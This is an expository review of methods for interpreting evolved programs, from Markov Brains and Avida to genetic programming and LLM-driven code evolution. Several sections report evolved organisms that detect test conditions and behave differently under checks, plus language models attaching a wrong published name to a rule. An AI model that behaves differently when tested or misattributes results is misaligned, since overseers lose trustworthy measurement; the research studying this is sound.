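To draw a flow diagram, Bohm and colleagues look, for each node, for sets of nodes whose states perfectly predict its state one time step later. They draw an arrow to the node from every member of these sets. An arrow is black if its source belongs to every such set, and red if at least one set doesn't include it. They also use the brain's wiring to eliminate sets that predict a node only by coincidence.

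### A delay made from two XORs

Bohm and colleagues first applied the method to a memory task. A brain received one random bit per time step and had to output the bits from one, three, five, seven and eight steps earlier. Of 250 evolved Markov Brains, 100 did this perfectly. The researchers present four of them. The simplest passes each bit from node to node, and a single node predicts each output.

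In another brain, no single node predicts the fifth output. Memory nodes 2 and 7 together predict it perfectly, but neither carries any information about it alone. The flow diagram shows where their values come from. Node 2 copies node 6, node 7 becomes the XOR of nodes 2 and 6, and the output becomes the XOR of nodes 2 and 7. Each update uses values from the previous time step.

Here is the process for a short sequence of bits in node 6:

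| Time step | Node 6 | Node 2 | Node 7 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | | |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output at steps 4, 5 and 6 is 1, 0, 1, which repeats the contents of node 6 from steps 1, 2 and 3. If node 6 holds the bit a and then the bit b, node 7 receives a XOR b. By then node 2 holds b, so the output is (a XOR b) XOR b, which equals a. The brain encrypts a with the next bit in the sequence and then decrypts it with the same bit, so the only effect is a delay of three steps.

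A chain of copies from node 6 to 2 to 7 to the output would produce the same delay with two fewer connections, but Bohm and colleagues report that the XOR method was not rare. With the XOR method, transfer entropy from node 7 to the output would be zero, but a knockout would show that the node matters. If node 7 were stuck at 0, the output would copy node 2 and deliver b instead of a, which would be right only half the time.

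Among brains that performed a block-catching task perfectly, those with more complicated information flow (more arrows in their flow diagrams) lost more fitness on average when the researchers mutated them. Having more genes could explain this in Markov Brains, but the same pattern appeared in recurrent neural networks, whose genomes all had the same number of working sites. Bohm and colleagues speculate that hidden information might help a population adapt to new conditions, but they didn't test this.

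### Perfect catches without full information

The block-catching task was harder than the one Marstaller and colleagues used. Blocks were two, three or four units wide and drifted left or right as they fell. The agent had to catch blocks two units wide and avoid those four units wide. It had to catch blocks three units wide if they were moving right and avoid them if they were moving left.

Bohm and colleagues analysed three Markov Brains that made no mistakes. They expected each brain's memory to contain answers to questions such as whether to catch the block by the last quarter of its fall. The memory nodes did hold more information than earlier in the fall, but for many of these questions, no combination of nodes held full information about the answer.

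The researchers offer two explanations. An agent can store information in its position relative to the block and recover it through its sensors, as some of Beer's agents may have done with the size of an object. Alternatively, the brain may settle on a behaviour and then lose the information that led to it.

The simplest of the three brains fits the second explanation better. Late in a block's fall, the agent's sensors don't detect the block, whether the agent is keeping a block of width two in its blind spot or avoiding a block. The sensors therefore can't distinguish these cases, and the flow diagram for this period has no arrows from the sensors. One memory node carries the direction of movement and controls the motors, so the agent only has to keep moving in the right direction.

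The agent's position relative to the block must still contain the decision, because it determines whether the agent catches the block. A perfect agent always ends in the right place, so its final relative position shows whether it was supposed to catch the block. The fragmentation matrices missed this information because they included only memory nodes.

### Where the flow diagrams fall short

With eight memory nodes, the matrix needs 255 columns. Each additional node roughly doubles that number, so 40 nodes would require about a trillion. Bohm and colleagues save time by starting with the smallest sets and stopping when they find one that is sufficient. This helps if a few nodes hold all the relevant information, but not if the information is spread over many nodes or absent. Shapley analysis also has too many combinations to test in large networks, but it can estimate averages from a random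 sample. Sampling is less suitable for Bohm and colleagues' method because it could easily miss the one small set that predicts a feature. Their method also requires simultaneous recordings of all the nodes, and they consider it practical only for small networks.

The most complex block-catching brain remained hard to explain, even with only eight memory nodes. It used all eight, and signals could take five time steps to travel from a sensor to a motor. Bohm and colleagues write that its flow diagram is "not sufficient to infer an algorithm", particularly because the computation changes as the block falls. A single diagram for the whole fall combines what the brain does while identifying the block with what it does afterwards.

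An arrow also shows that one node helps to predict another, but not which function the gate computes. The two-XOR delay was an easy case because when two random bits carry no information separately but determine an output together, the function has to be XOR or its inverse. For three inputs there are 256 possible functions, and the diagram alone often can't identify the right one.

A separate diagram for the last quarter of the fall was simpler but still ambiguous. Sensor 2 and memory node 4, together with either sensor 4 or memory node 7, predicted the next state of memory node 4, and the brain's wiring allowed either route. More recordings of the same trials wouldn't settle which one the brain uses. Researchers could find out by making gates read sensor 4 as a constant, then doing the same with memory node 7, and checking each time whether memory node 4 still behaves as before.

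## 2001–2026: classifying organisms by tests of their behaviour

Tracing a program or mapping its information flow takes so much work that researchers do it for only a few organisms. To compare thousands, they usually classify each organism by its outputs rather than its mechanism. A computer can do this automatically, but the classification depends on which inputs the organism receives and may not hold if the organism behaves differently outside the test.

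### Matching outputs to functions

Avida identifies an organism's logic functions by comparing every output with the inputs, according to the software's documentation page *Tasks*. Four bits can describe any logic function of two inputs, according to Devosoft's *Design of Logic Environments*, a guide from the Avida team. Each bit gives the output for one of the input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. A test that leaves out one pair can't distinguish two functions that differ only on that pair. OR and XOR, for instance, differ only when both inputs are 1.

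XOR and OR give different outputs only when both input bits are 1, which happens a quarter of the time with random bits. A program that computes XOR would therefore pass a one-bit test for OR with probability 3/4, and a 32-bit test with probability (3/4)³², or about 1 in 10,000. Avida's inputs include every pair of bit values several times, which rules out even this small chance of error.

A match shows which function connects this output to these inputs, but not what the program does with other inputs. Suppose a program computes NOT, then shifts all the bits one place to the right and back again. The last bit is always 0, so the answer is correct only if the input was odd. This program would pass one random test half the time, and ten in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. In general, a program that is wrong for a share e of all inputs passes k independent random tests with probability (1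 − e)ᵏ. If it is wrong for 1% of inputs, researchers need 299 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it.

Avida's usual procedure is more lenient than this, because it credits an organism with a function as soon as one output matches. Fortuna found that organisms whose phenotype varied with their inputs ran an average of 33 input-output instructions before reproducing, or 65 if the inputs also changed which instructions ran. With 33 outputs, the faulty NOT program would almost certainly get credit for NOT, and even a program that was right only once in 100 outputs would have a 28% chance of getting credit. A catalogue entry of "NOT" therefore means the organism produced at least one correct answer during the test.

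### A catalogue of 512,000 genomes

Fortuna and colleagues used these tests to study how genomes map to phenotypes. There are about 3 × 10¹⁴¹ possible genomes of 100 instructions but only 2⁹ = 512 possible phenotypes, because a phenotype is defined by which of nine logic functions the organism performs. The researchers had to generate 1.5 billion random genomes to find 1,000 that could reproduce. None of the 1,000 performed any logic function, and all 2.5 million of their single mutants had only 13 phenotypes among them.

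To find the remaining phenotypes, the researchers started a population from each of the 1,000 genomes and rewarded all nine functions. The populations eventually produced every phenotype, although some were very hard to find. The researchers then took random walks from the genomes evolution had found. At each step, they replaced two random instructions and undid the change if the organism could no longer reproduce or its phenotype was different. They kept the genome that remained after 1,000 successful steps. Repeating this gave them 1,000 genomes for each phenotype, or 512,000 in total.

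The catalogue let them estimate how common each phenotype is without sampling astronomical numbers of genomes. Every mutation that turns phenotype i into phenotype j has a reverse that turns j into i, so there are equally many in each direction. If Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of genomes with each phenotype, the probabilities that a random mutation makes the change are related by

p(i→j) / p(j→i) = Nⱼ / Nᵢ

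If mutations turn phenotype j into phenotype i 1,000 times as often as they turn i into j, phenotype i must have 1,000 times as many genomes. By this method, for every 1,000 genomes that reproduce but perform no function, about one performs only the simplest function. For every 10¹¹, about one performs only EQU.

Mutations were more likely to disrupt complex phenotypes than simple ones, but also more likely to turn them into new ones. A genome with a complex phenotype had a larger share of the possible new phenotypes within one mutation, even when the researchers counted only changes that added a function. Simple phenotypes still gave access to more new phenotypes overall, because many more genomes have them. This last result is an estimate that covers only 13 phenotypes and assumes that the number of new phenotypes grows in proportion to the number of genomes.

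The test's limit of 2,000 instructions is another weak point. Fortuna and colleagues chose it because doubling it revealed no more viable organisms among ten million random genomes. But at the rate they had measured, a sample that size would contain only about seven viable organisms, so the check could easily have missed slow replicators even if they were fairly common among viable organisms.

### Labels that depend on the inputs

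The 2017 catalogue listed each genome's phenotype for one sequence of inputs. In his 2022 study, Fortuna ran the same 512,000 genomes with 1,000 different input sequences, which he called environments. He also recorded which instructions ran each time, and in what order.

| Phenotypes across environments | Same instructions run every time | Different instructions run |
|---|---|---|
| One | 52% | 3% |
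| More than one | 29% | 16% |

So for 45% of the genomes, the original label was correct only for some inputs. Most of these organisms ran the same instructions every time, as the faulty NOT program would. In the others, the inputs also changed the processor's path through the genome. As a result, 15% of genomes failed to reproduce in at least one environment.

The 45% figure may not apply to populations evolving under selection. The random walks used to fill the catalogue accepted any mutation that preserved the phenotype in one environment, so nothing favoured genomes that worked reliably in others. The catalogue also includes the same number of genomes for every phenotype, although some phenotypes are far more common than others.

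A later searchable database deals with this problem by storing a separate phenotype for each environment. Ortega and colleagues created its vocabulary, an ontology with 670 classes, which defines terms and their relationships in a form that a computer can use. The database can therefore infer, for example, that a genome with different phenotypes in different environments belongs to a "plastic" organism.

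In *avidaR*, Ortega and Fortuna (2023) describe the database and the software for searching it. The database contains 1,012,000 organisms: the 512,000 from the catalogue, and all 2,500 single mutants of each of 200 organisms. For each organism in each of 1,000 environments, it records the phenotype, the instructions run, whether the organism could reproduce and how many instructions that took. A researcher can therefore look up a mutation that removes a function and check whether it also changes the path of execution through the genome.

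Such searches still require careful definitions. As an example, Ortega and Fortuna compared how quickly plastic and non-plastic organisms reproduce, with ten organisms in each group. Their published code labels an organism plastic if it performed a function in all ten environments tested, and non-plastic if it did so in only one. These labels seem to be swapped. If so, the example's tentative conclusion, that plasticity slows reproduction in organisms with simple phenotypes but not complex ones, would also be reversed.

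### Organisms that stopped replicating during the test

If selection acts on the results of a test, organisms can evolve to behave differently during it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a case from Charles Ofria's study of how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. He wanted to separate the advantage of being robust to harmful mutations from that of performing rewarded functions, which speeds up replication, so he tried to prevent any improvement in replication rate. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

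"You'd think that would turn off any further adaptation," Ofria told Discover in 2005. Replication rates stayed constant at first but then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated faster than their parents in the normal environment.

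Ofria next gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved that performed the rewarded functions only some of the time. An organism that performed a function half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test, and if it survived, it could benefit from the function in the normal environment. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so exact copies of a survivor would have kept the advantage without being tested again.

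Matching the inputs removed the clue that a test was under way, but one short test still couldn't measure an average replication rate. In the end, Ofria tracked replication rates along each lineage and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

The account describes what the organisms did but doesn't include their code or an execution trace, so it doesn't show how they distinguished the test inputs from others. A simple mechanism may have been enough. For example, if the fixed inputs always made one register larger than another, a single comparison could have sent the program down a path that never reached its copying code.

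### Halting early during a check

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* and include the code of some of the programs. They evolved 32-byte programs for a simulated Z80 microprocessor. The programs began as random bytes, and a program could copy itself only while it shared a 64-byte memory with another program.

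Before an interaction, the system checked whether one of the two programs could evaluate a polynomial, such as n² + n. It put a number from 0 to 15 in register D, ran the program for up to 512 instructions and read the answer from register E. To pass, a program had to give the right answer for three different inputs. Programs that failed had a 30% chance of interacting, and those that passed had a higher chance.

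There are 560 ways to choose three inputs from 16. A program that is right for m of the inputs passes with a probability of m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 divided by 560:

| Correct inputs out of 16 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 10% |
| 12 | 39% |
| 15 | 81% |
| 16 | 100% |

Cicala and colleagues say that testing a program on three inputs makes accidental success highly improbable. This is true of programs that are right for only a few inputs, but a program that is wrong for only one input usually passes the test. For their results, the researchers used a stricter standard, counting a polynomial as solved only if at least 10% of the programs assigned to it were right for all 16 inputs.

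Even a program that meets this standard may not compute the polynomial for larger numbers. One evolved program for n² + n includes a jump that takes place only if subtracting 1 from a register causes an arithmetic overflow. The researchers note that this never happens with inputs up to 15. An input of 128 would cause an overflow, and the program would then run different code.

To encourage efficiency, the researchers made long checks costly. A program that passed had an interaction probability of

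p = 1 − C × k/512

where k is the average number of instructions it ran during the check and C sets the cost. With C = 0.7, a program that gave the right answers but never halted had a probability of 0.3, the same as if it had failed. Programs evolved that stopped as soon as they had the answer, and the average number of instructions fell as C rose, with a rank correlation of −0.61.

Halting early saves instructions during the check, but a program that halts too early in an interaction never copies itself. A program can use the value in register D to halt early only during the check. D is always 0 at the start of an interaction, but during the check it holds the input, which is non-zero in 15 cases out of 16. In a minority of simulations, programs evolved that halted only if D was not 0.

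To measure how often this happened, the researchers ran 100 simulations at each of eight values of C, from 0 to 0.7. They took every program in the final populations that gave the right answer for one random input, and ran it once with that input in D and once with 0 in D. The other half of the memory contained only zeros both times.

| Halts with the input in D | Halts with 0 in D | Category |
|---|---|---|
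| yes | yes | both |
| yes | no | validation only (conditional halting) |
| no | yes | interaction only |
| no | no | neither |

Conditional halting was a minority strategy at every value of the cost C. It became more common as C rose, but the rank correlation was only 0.21. The method misses about one conditional halter in 16, because the two runs are identical if the random input is 0.

It may have been rare partly because the advantage was small. Some programs used D to skip their copying code during the check, which saved 32 to 46 instructions. That raised a program's chance of interacting by only two or three percentage points at the usual cost of C = 0.3, and by four to six at C = 0.7.

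### Varying the cues and reading the code

A check differs from an interaction both in D and in the other half of the memory, which contains zeros during a check and the partner's program during an interaction. A program could respond to either difference, but the halting test changed only D. To find out whether a program behaves differently under test, researchers need to vary every cue that separates the test from normal running, separately and together.

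Z80 instructions have different lengths, so the meaning of a byte depends on where the processor starts reading. When the processor runs one evolved program for n² from the beginning, it reads the two bytes of the copy instruction as part of a longer instruction that loads a number from memory. If D isn't 0, the program then calculates n² and halts. If D is 0, it jumps back into the middle of the load instruction, where the rest of its bytes mean "set the counter, then copy". Someone who translated the bytes once, from start to finish, would find no copy instruction.

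Tracing this code by hand, with zeros in the other half of the memory, shows that it halts whether or not D is 0, so the halting test would put it in the "both" category. But the program copies itself in only one of these cases, and the categories don't record that difference.

The result changes if the partner is an identical program, as it often would be once one type has spread. The load instruction reads two bytes from the partner's half of the memory into the copy counter. The program later replaces one of these bytes, but the other leaves the counter at 53,536 instead of 32. The program then copies itself repeatedly until it reaches the 512-instruction limit, without halting. The extra copying is harmless because it writes the same bytes each time. But the test would have classified the program as halting in both situations, when it actually halts only during the check.

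Researchers can vary only the cues they have thought of, so they also need to examine the mechanism. In another case from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. Some scored highly even though they had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, so they couldn't have been learning to recognise the objects. On closer analysis, the researchers found that food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its response after each reward or punishment, whatever the object was. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

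## Simplifying evolved source code, from genetic programming to language models

A program's mechanism is easier to examine once the code that does nothing is gone. Researchers in genetic programming, which John Koza set out in a 1992 book, have long tried to remove such code automatically. Genetic programs usually don't copy themselves. Instead, a separate system runs each one on a set of test cases, scores it, and produces offspring from the better ones by mutation and by crossover, which swaps pieces of code between two parents.

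Programs evolved by genetic programming tend to keep growing after their scores have stopped improving, a problem called bloat. Javed, Gobet and Lane (2022), in *Simplification of genetic programs*, review ways to shrink them so that people can understand them. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* gives two possible reasons for the growth. The first is that each behaviour has a minimum program length but no maximum, because useless code can always be added. The second is that useless code may protect the useful code, since crossover is less likely to break code that takes up little of the program.

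In linear genetic programming, where a program is a list of instructions that store their results in registers, a simpler reason for instructions with no effect is that they write to registers nothing will read. With four registers, one of which holds the output, this is true of three quarters of the possible last instructions. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) explains that the share is smaller earlier in the list, where more registers are still in use.

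### Code with no effect

The following program reads an input x and returns whatever is in r0 at the end. All registers start at 0.

| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | r2 = x × x |
| 2 | r3 = x + 5 |
| 3 | r1 = r2 + x |
| 4 | r2 = r3 × 2 |
| 5 | run the next line only if x > 100 |
| 6 | r1 = r1 × 2 |
| 7 | r4 = r1 − r1 |
| 8 | r0 = r1 + r4 |

For inputs up to 100, the program returns x² + x, and only lines 1, 3 and 8 contribute. Lines 2 and 4 have no effect because their results never reach r0. The result of line 7 reaches r0 but is always 0. Lines 5 and 6 double the result when x is above 100, so someone who tested the program only on small numbers could not tell them from the useless lines.

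The same problem occurs in programs built from logic functions. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) points out that if one input to an AND is 0 in every test case, the code that computes the other input has no effect. If that 0 comes from combining a value with its own inverse, it will be 0 whatever the program is given. But if the test cases just happen not to produce a 1 there, new data could make the unused code affect the result.

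### Working backwards from the output

Brameier and Banzhaf (2001), in *A Comparison of Linear Genetic Programming and Neural Networks in Medical Data Mining*, use a method that finds disconnected code without running the program. It starts at the last instruction with a list of needed registers that contains only the output register. Moving backwards, it keeps each instruction that writes to a needed register, takes that register off the list, and adds the registers that the instruction reads. It deletes every instruction that writes to a register not on the list.

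| Line | Registers needed after it | Decision | Registers needed before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | r0 | keep | r1, r4 |
| 7 | r1, r4 | keep | r1 |
| 6, with the condition in 5 | r1 | keep both | r1 |
| 4 | r1 | delete | r1 |
| 3 | r1 | keep | r2 |
| 2 | r2 | delete | r2 |
| 1 | r2 | keep | none |

Line 6 doesn't always run. When x is 100 or less, r1 keeps its earlier value, so r1 has to stay on the list. Line 4 writes to r2 after line 3 has read it, so the write doesn't affect line 3.

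The shortened program has six lines and gives the same output as the original for every input. It still contains line 7 of the original, because the method follows connections and doesn't do the arithmetic that would show that line's result is always 0.

Thompson removed unconnected cells from his tone circuit on the same principle, but some of them mattered because they affected their neighbours physically. In a linear genetic program, values travel only through registers, so the guarantee holds. The guarantee is harder to give for an Avida organism. An instruction near the end of a loop can affect one near the start on the next pass, so the analysis has to repeat until the list of needed registers stops changing. Even then, deleting an instruction shifts the ones after it, which could have disrupted the organism that took its target step count from an instruction's position.

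### Deleting code at random

A cruder method is to delete something, run the program again and see whether anything changes. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) tested this on programs in Push, a language designed for evolution. As in Avida, any sequence of instructions is a legal program, so deletions never cause a syntax error. In the basic version, each step usually removes one or two random pieces of code, and the deletion stays only if the program makes exactly the same errors on the training cases as before. Each simplification has 10,000 steps.

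With training inputs between 0 and 100, this method could cut the eight-line program to lines 1, 3 and 8. The result is half as long as the one from the backward pass and easier to read, but it is wrong for every input above 100.

Helmuth and colleagues measured how often something similar happens in practice. They took about 900 evolved programs that had solved one of 24 programming exercises on the training cases, and simplified each one 100 times with each of five versions of the method. Most programs shrank to half their size or less. They then ran the original and simplified programs on new test cases.

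| Original program | Simplifications | Passed all new cases afterwards | Failed some afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all new cases | 293,000 | 289,265 | 3,735 |
| Failed some new cases | 156,404 | 53,787 | 102,617 |

Simplification repaired faulty programs about a third of the time and broke working ones only about 1% of the time, probably because much of the deleted code had evolved to fit particular training cases. This is a good result for someone who wants a working program. But repairs are as much of a problem as breakages for someone who wants to explain the original program, because either way the simplified program behaves differently, and an explanation of it is partly wrong about the original. Repairs and breakages together account for 57,522 simplifications, or 13% of the total. The share of simplifications that changed behavior is at least that high, because a program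 and its simplified version can both fail but on different cases.

The outcome also depends on chance. One program for an exercise called Double Letters passed all the new cases, but when the basic method simplified it 100 times, only 37 of the results did. Repeating the simplification and comparing the results with the original on new inputs would reveal this instability. Moreno's skeleton genomes vary in the same way, because the order of the knockouts affects which sites survive.

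Helmuth and colleagues found Push programs that used the number of instructions waiting to run as a numerical constant, without ever running those instructions. Deleting one of these instructions changes the constant, but replacing it with an instruction that does nothing leaves the constant unchanged. Two of the five versions of the simplification method therefore include such replacements, for much the same reason that researchers use null instructions for knockouts in Avida.

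### Disabling a whole class of instructions

Even a simplified program can be too long to explain line by line. Researchers can instead disable every instruction of one kind at once to find out which kind of mechanism the program uses. Lalejini, Moreno and Ofria (2020) did this in *Tag-based regulation of modules in genetic programming improves context-dependent problem solving*, with programs made of separate modules. Each module has a tag, a string of 256 bits, and an incoming signal runs the module whose tag best matches the signal's own tag.

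The researchers added instructions that let a program change these matches while it runs, much as genes in a cell switch one another on and off. Each module has a regulation value R, which starts at 0, and its match score is multiplied by 1.1ᴿ. Suppose two modules match a signal with scores of 0.80 and 0.70, so the first one responds. If it then lowers its own R to −2, its score falls to 0.66, and the next identical signal runs the second module instead.

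One task required a program to respond differently each time the same signal arrived, up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. Between signals, a program could keep information only in its regulation values or in a shared memory. Lalejini and colleagues took the 672 successful programs that had access to regulation and disabled all regulation instructions, then all shared-memory instructions, then both. A program relied on a mechanism if disabling it lowered its score. By this test, 661 programs relied on regulation. The researchers then disabled the raising and lowering of match scores separately:

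| What the program needed | Programs |
|---|---|
| Lowering only | 392 |
| Raising only | 7 |
| Both | 259 |
| Either one | 3 |

The last three programs contain redundancy between whole classes of instruction.

To find out how the modules interact, the researchers recorded execution traces and drew a network for each, with an arrow from one module to another whenever the first changed the second's regulation value. In the signal-counting programs, many arrows led from a module back to itself, because a module repressed itself after giving its response. The next-best match then handled the next signal, as in the example above.

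Such a network describes one run, not the whole program. Lalejini and colleagues also evolved a calculator for logic functions, and the same program produced different networks when it computed NAND and NOR. They found programs with regulation substantially harder to read by hand than programs without it, and said the networks and traces helped greatly.

Disabling regulation sometimes improved a program. In another task, regulation was unnecessary because each of 16 signals had its own fixed response. During evolution, each program was tested on only one random order of the signals. All 200 populations with access to regulation produced a program with a perfect score, but 18 of these programs failed when tested on 5,000 other orders. Five of the 18 worked in every order once their regulation instructions were disabled. Those instructions were unnecessary in the order used during evolution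 and harmful in others, like the code whose deletion repaired some of the Push programs.

### Programs written by language models

In newer systems, a language model proposes the mutations. It receives a parent program with that program's score, along with some other successful programs, and writes a modified version, usually in Python. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, both work this way. The resulting programs have meaningful variable names, comments, and often a docstring (a description at the top of the code).

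Several researchers regard such programs as interpretable by construction. Brown, He and colleagues (2025) write in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* that requiring solutions in the form of code gives them "intrinsic interpretability", because an expert can examine the code directly. Nobody has to decode a string of letters or guess what a register is for, but a reader may still not be able to tell which parts of the code matter or why they work.

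In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to model how people and four language models play rock-paper-scissors. The players faced simple computer opponents for 300 rounds at a time, and the evolved programs had to predict each player's next move. The researchers scored the programs on accuracy and on Halstead effort, a measure of complexity based on the number of operators and operands in the code.

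Many programs predicted almost equally well but differed widely in complexity. For each player, the researchers therefore chose the simplest program whose fit was within 0.005 of the best, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.333. This leaves out code that improves the fit only slightly. Such code may be overfitting, though it could also reflect a real but minor part of how someone plays.

All the chosen programs learn which moves have paid off and keep a record of the opponent's habits. The main difference is the size of that record:

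| Player | What the program records about the opponent | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, GPT OSS 120B | how often each move occurs | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | how often each move follows each previous move | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | a larger table of the same general kind | 27 |

The researchers suggest that this is why the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did. They describe the programs as hypotheses and don't claim that the players work this way. Readable code gives direct access only to the program's mechanism, not the player's. A recurrent neural network with a completely different structure predicted the human moves about as well. The programs for GPT 5.1 and the two Gemini models also predicted one another's players well, although one stores three times as many numbers as the others. So a good fit doesn't show that a player keeps a table of a particular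 size.

### Three summaries of the same code

When there are too many programs for people to read, researchers can ask language models to explain them. In *InferenceEvolve*, Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026) evolved programs that estimate the effect of a treatment, such as a job-training scheme, from data in which people weren't necessarily assigned to it at random. The evolved programs had a median of 104 lines, compared with 54 for the standard programs.

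Three language models each translated every program into a paragraph in the style of a scientific paper, with instructions to describe only what the code did. They also classified the 96 final programs. They agreed on the general family of methods for 84 programs, but on the most similar published method for only 42. Two graduate students with expertise in the field reviewed the results.

The models' agreement on families is useful evidence, but it is weaker than agreement between independent measurements because all three models read the same variable names and comments. A misleading name could lead them to the same mistake. Their disagreement about published methods doesn't necessarily mean they misread the code, since a program that combines several methods may have no single closest match.

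The summaries also list new components, such as "cross-fitting", which appeared in 41 programs, but they don't show whether these components improve the estimates. In one run, the typical error fell from 33.1 to 15.2 as the program gained four features: a comparison with earlier years, a calculation of changes since then, an adjustment for trends, and a method called cluster-robust inference. Cluster-robust inference normally changes the calculated uncertainty of an estimate but not the estimate itself, so it probably contributed nothing to the fall in error. The history alone doesn't show how much each of the other three features contributed.

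### A proof, and a wrong name

Brown and colleagues used OpenEvolve to look for bijections, rules that pair every member of one set with exactly one member of another. It solved one of three problems. In the solved problem, the first set contains grid paths from (0, 0) to (2n, 2n) that take steps north (N) or east (E) and avoid the diagonal points (1, 1), (3, 3) and so on. The second set contains the paths between the same corners that never go below the diagonal.

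The successful program cuts a path at its first return to the diagonal. It removes the first and last steps of the first piece and, if that piece was below the diagonal, swaps N and E in what remains. The result is X. The program then applies the same procedure to the rest of the path to get Y. If the first piece was above the diagonal, the output is N X E Y. Otherwise, it is N Y E X. For n = 1, NNEE stays the same and EENN becomes NENE.

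Reversing the rule requires knowing which part of the output is X. The first piece always contains an even number of N steps, and the program removes one, so X contains an odd number, while Y contains an even number. Counting the N steps therefore identifies X, which proves that no two paths share an output. The program's docstring, more than 600 words long, describes a more complicated test that inverts both parts and compares the results. The readable code and docstring made the counting proof easy to find, but they do not themselves prove that the rule works.

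In the second problem, no run found a valid rule. The best program reached 13 of the 14 required results in the test case. Some of the language models' responses gave the name of a real published solution, the Billey–Jockusch–Stanley bijection, to a different rule. A reader who trusted the name would have assumed mathematicians had already proved the rule correct.

Differences in wording can also mislead, because programs that look very different as text can compute the same rule. The 73 programs OpenEvolve produced during the successful run computed only 26 different rules. Brown and colleagues also had a language model judge each program, including whether the code did what its docstring described, but repeated judgements of the same program gave scores across the entire possible range.

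Reading the code did expose a different kind of failure. In the third problem, a program got a near-perfect score by searching through paths until it found one with the required property, which gave no insight into how the two sets correspond. A mathematician would see this immediately in the code but could not tell from the score.

### Testing what a name suggests

Names and comments are a good source of hypotheses. A variable called "propensity" in a causal estimator probably relates to the probability of receiving treatment, and a reader can use the name to find the relevant literature. But names and comments normally have no effect on what the program does, so a later mutation can alter a calculation and leave its old name in place. In the rock-paper-scissors programs, a separate step fits the numerical parameters to the data, so a section labelled as a model of the opponent could in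 principle receive a weight close to zero. Useless code looks the same as working code in Avida, and in Python it can also have a convincing name and a paragraph explaining its purpose.

Ablation, the machine-learning term for a knockout, can test such an explanation if the explanation makes a specific prediction. If a comment describes a line as correcting for trends over time, setting the correction to zero should increase the error on data with a trend and barely change it on data without one. If the error doesn't change in either case, the line may be useless, or another part of the program may make the same correction.

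That second possibility is common in causal estimators, because some of them are redundant by design. The three language models classified 19 of the 96 final programs as doubly robust (DR) learners. These combine a model of the outcome with a model of who receives the treatment, and with enough data, only one of the two has to be right. An ablation may therefore have to replace both to show any effect.

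## 2024–2026: programs that arise from random code

In Tierra and Avida, every organism descends from an ancestor that a person wrote, so researchers know how the first organism copied itself. In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues described experiments that started with random bytes and had no such ancestor. After millions of steps, the bytes included programs that copied themselves. Researchers then had to explain where the first self-replicator came from as well as how it worked.

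### Random tapes that begin to copy

Agüera y Arcas describes the set-up in Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*. A "soup" contains thousands of tapes, each a string of 64 random bytes. The system repeatedly picks two tapes at random, joins them end to end, runs the resulting 128 bytes as one program, separates the halves and puts them back. The language, BFF, is a variant of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Code and data share the tape, so a running program can overwrite itself and the tape joined to it.

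At first very little happens, because only seven of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. A random tape contains fewer than two instructions on average, and the system skips every other byte. After millions of interactions, programs that copy whole tapes appear. Copying a tape requires a loop, so the number of operations per interaction suddenly rises from a couple to thousands. Copies of these programs then fill the soup.

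Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cleaned up one of these replicators and published it. It uses a version of BFF with two heads, one that reads and one that writes, which both start at byte 0. The program opens with eight instructions:

| Byte | Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `[` | starts the outer loop |
| 1 | `[` | starts the inner loop |
| 2 | `{` | moves the write head back one byte |
| 3 | `.` | copies the byte under the read head to the write head's position |
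| 4 | `>` | moves the read head forward one byte |
| 5 | `]` | returns to byte 1 unless the byte under the read head is 0 |
| 6 | `-` | subtracts 1 from the byte under the read head |
| 7 | `]` | returns to byte 0 unless that byte is now 0 |

The joined tapes form a ring, so the write head's first move takes it from byte 0 to byte 127. The loop copies byte 0 to byte 127, byte 1 to byte 126, and so on. After 64 passes, the partner's half contains the whole program in reverse. But the program ends with the same eight instructions it begins with, in reverse order, so it reads the same in both directions and the reversed copy is exact. If the loop keeps running, it copies the partner's half back over the original, which changes nothing.

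If the read head reaches a 0, the inner loop ends. Subtracting 1 then turns the 0 into 255, the highest value a byte can hold, and the outer loop starts the copying again.

### A tag on every byte

The finished program doesn't show how it arose, so the researchers tagged every byte with the time and place of its origin. A copied byte keeps its tag, so once a replicator has spread, thousands of tapes carry the same tags. The researchers can then trace those tags back to where the first replicator appeared.

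The tags can also show what a replicator was made from. In one run that Antikythera's chapter illustrates, a program that copied its full tape appeared just before the run reached six million interactions. Its parts were modified copies of a shorter replicator that copied itself imperfectly.

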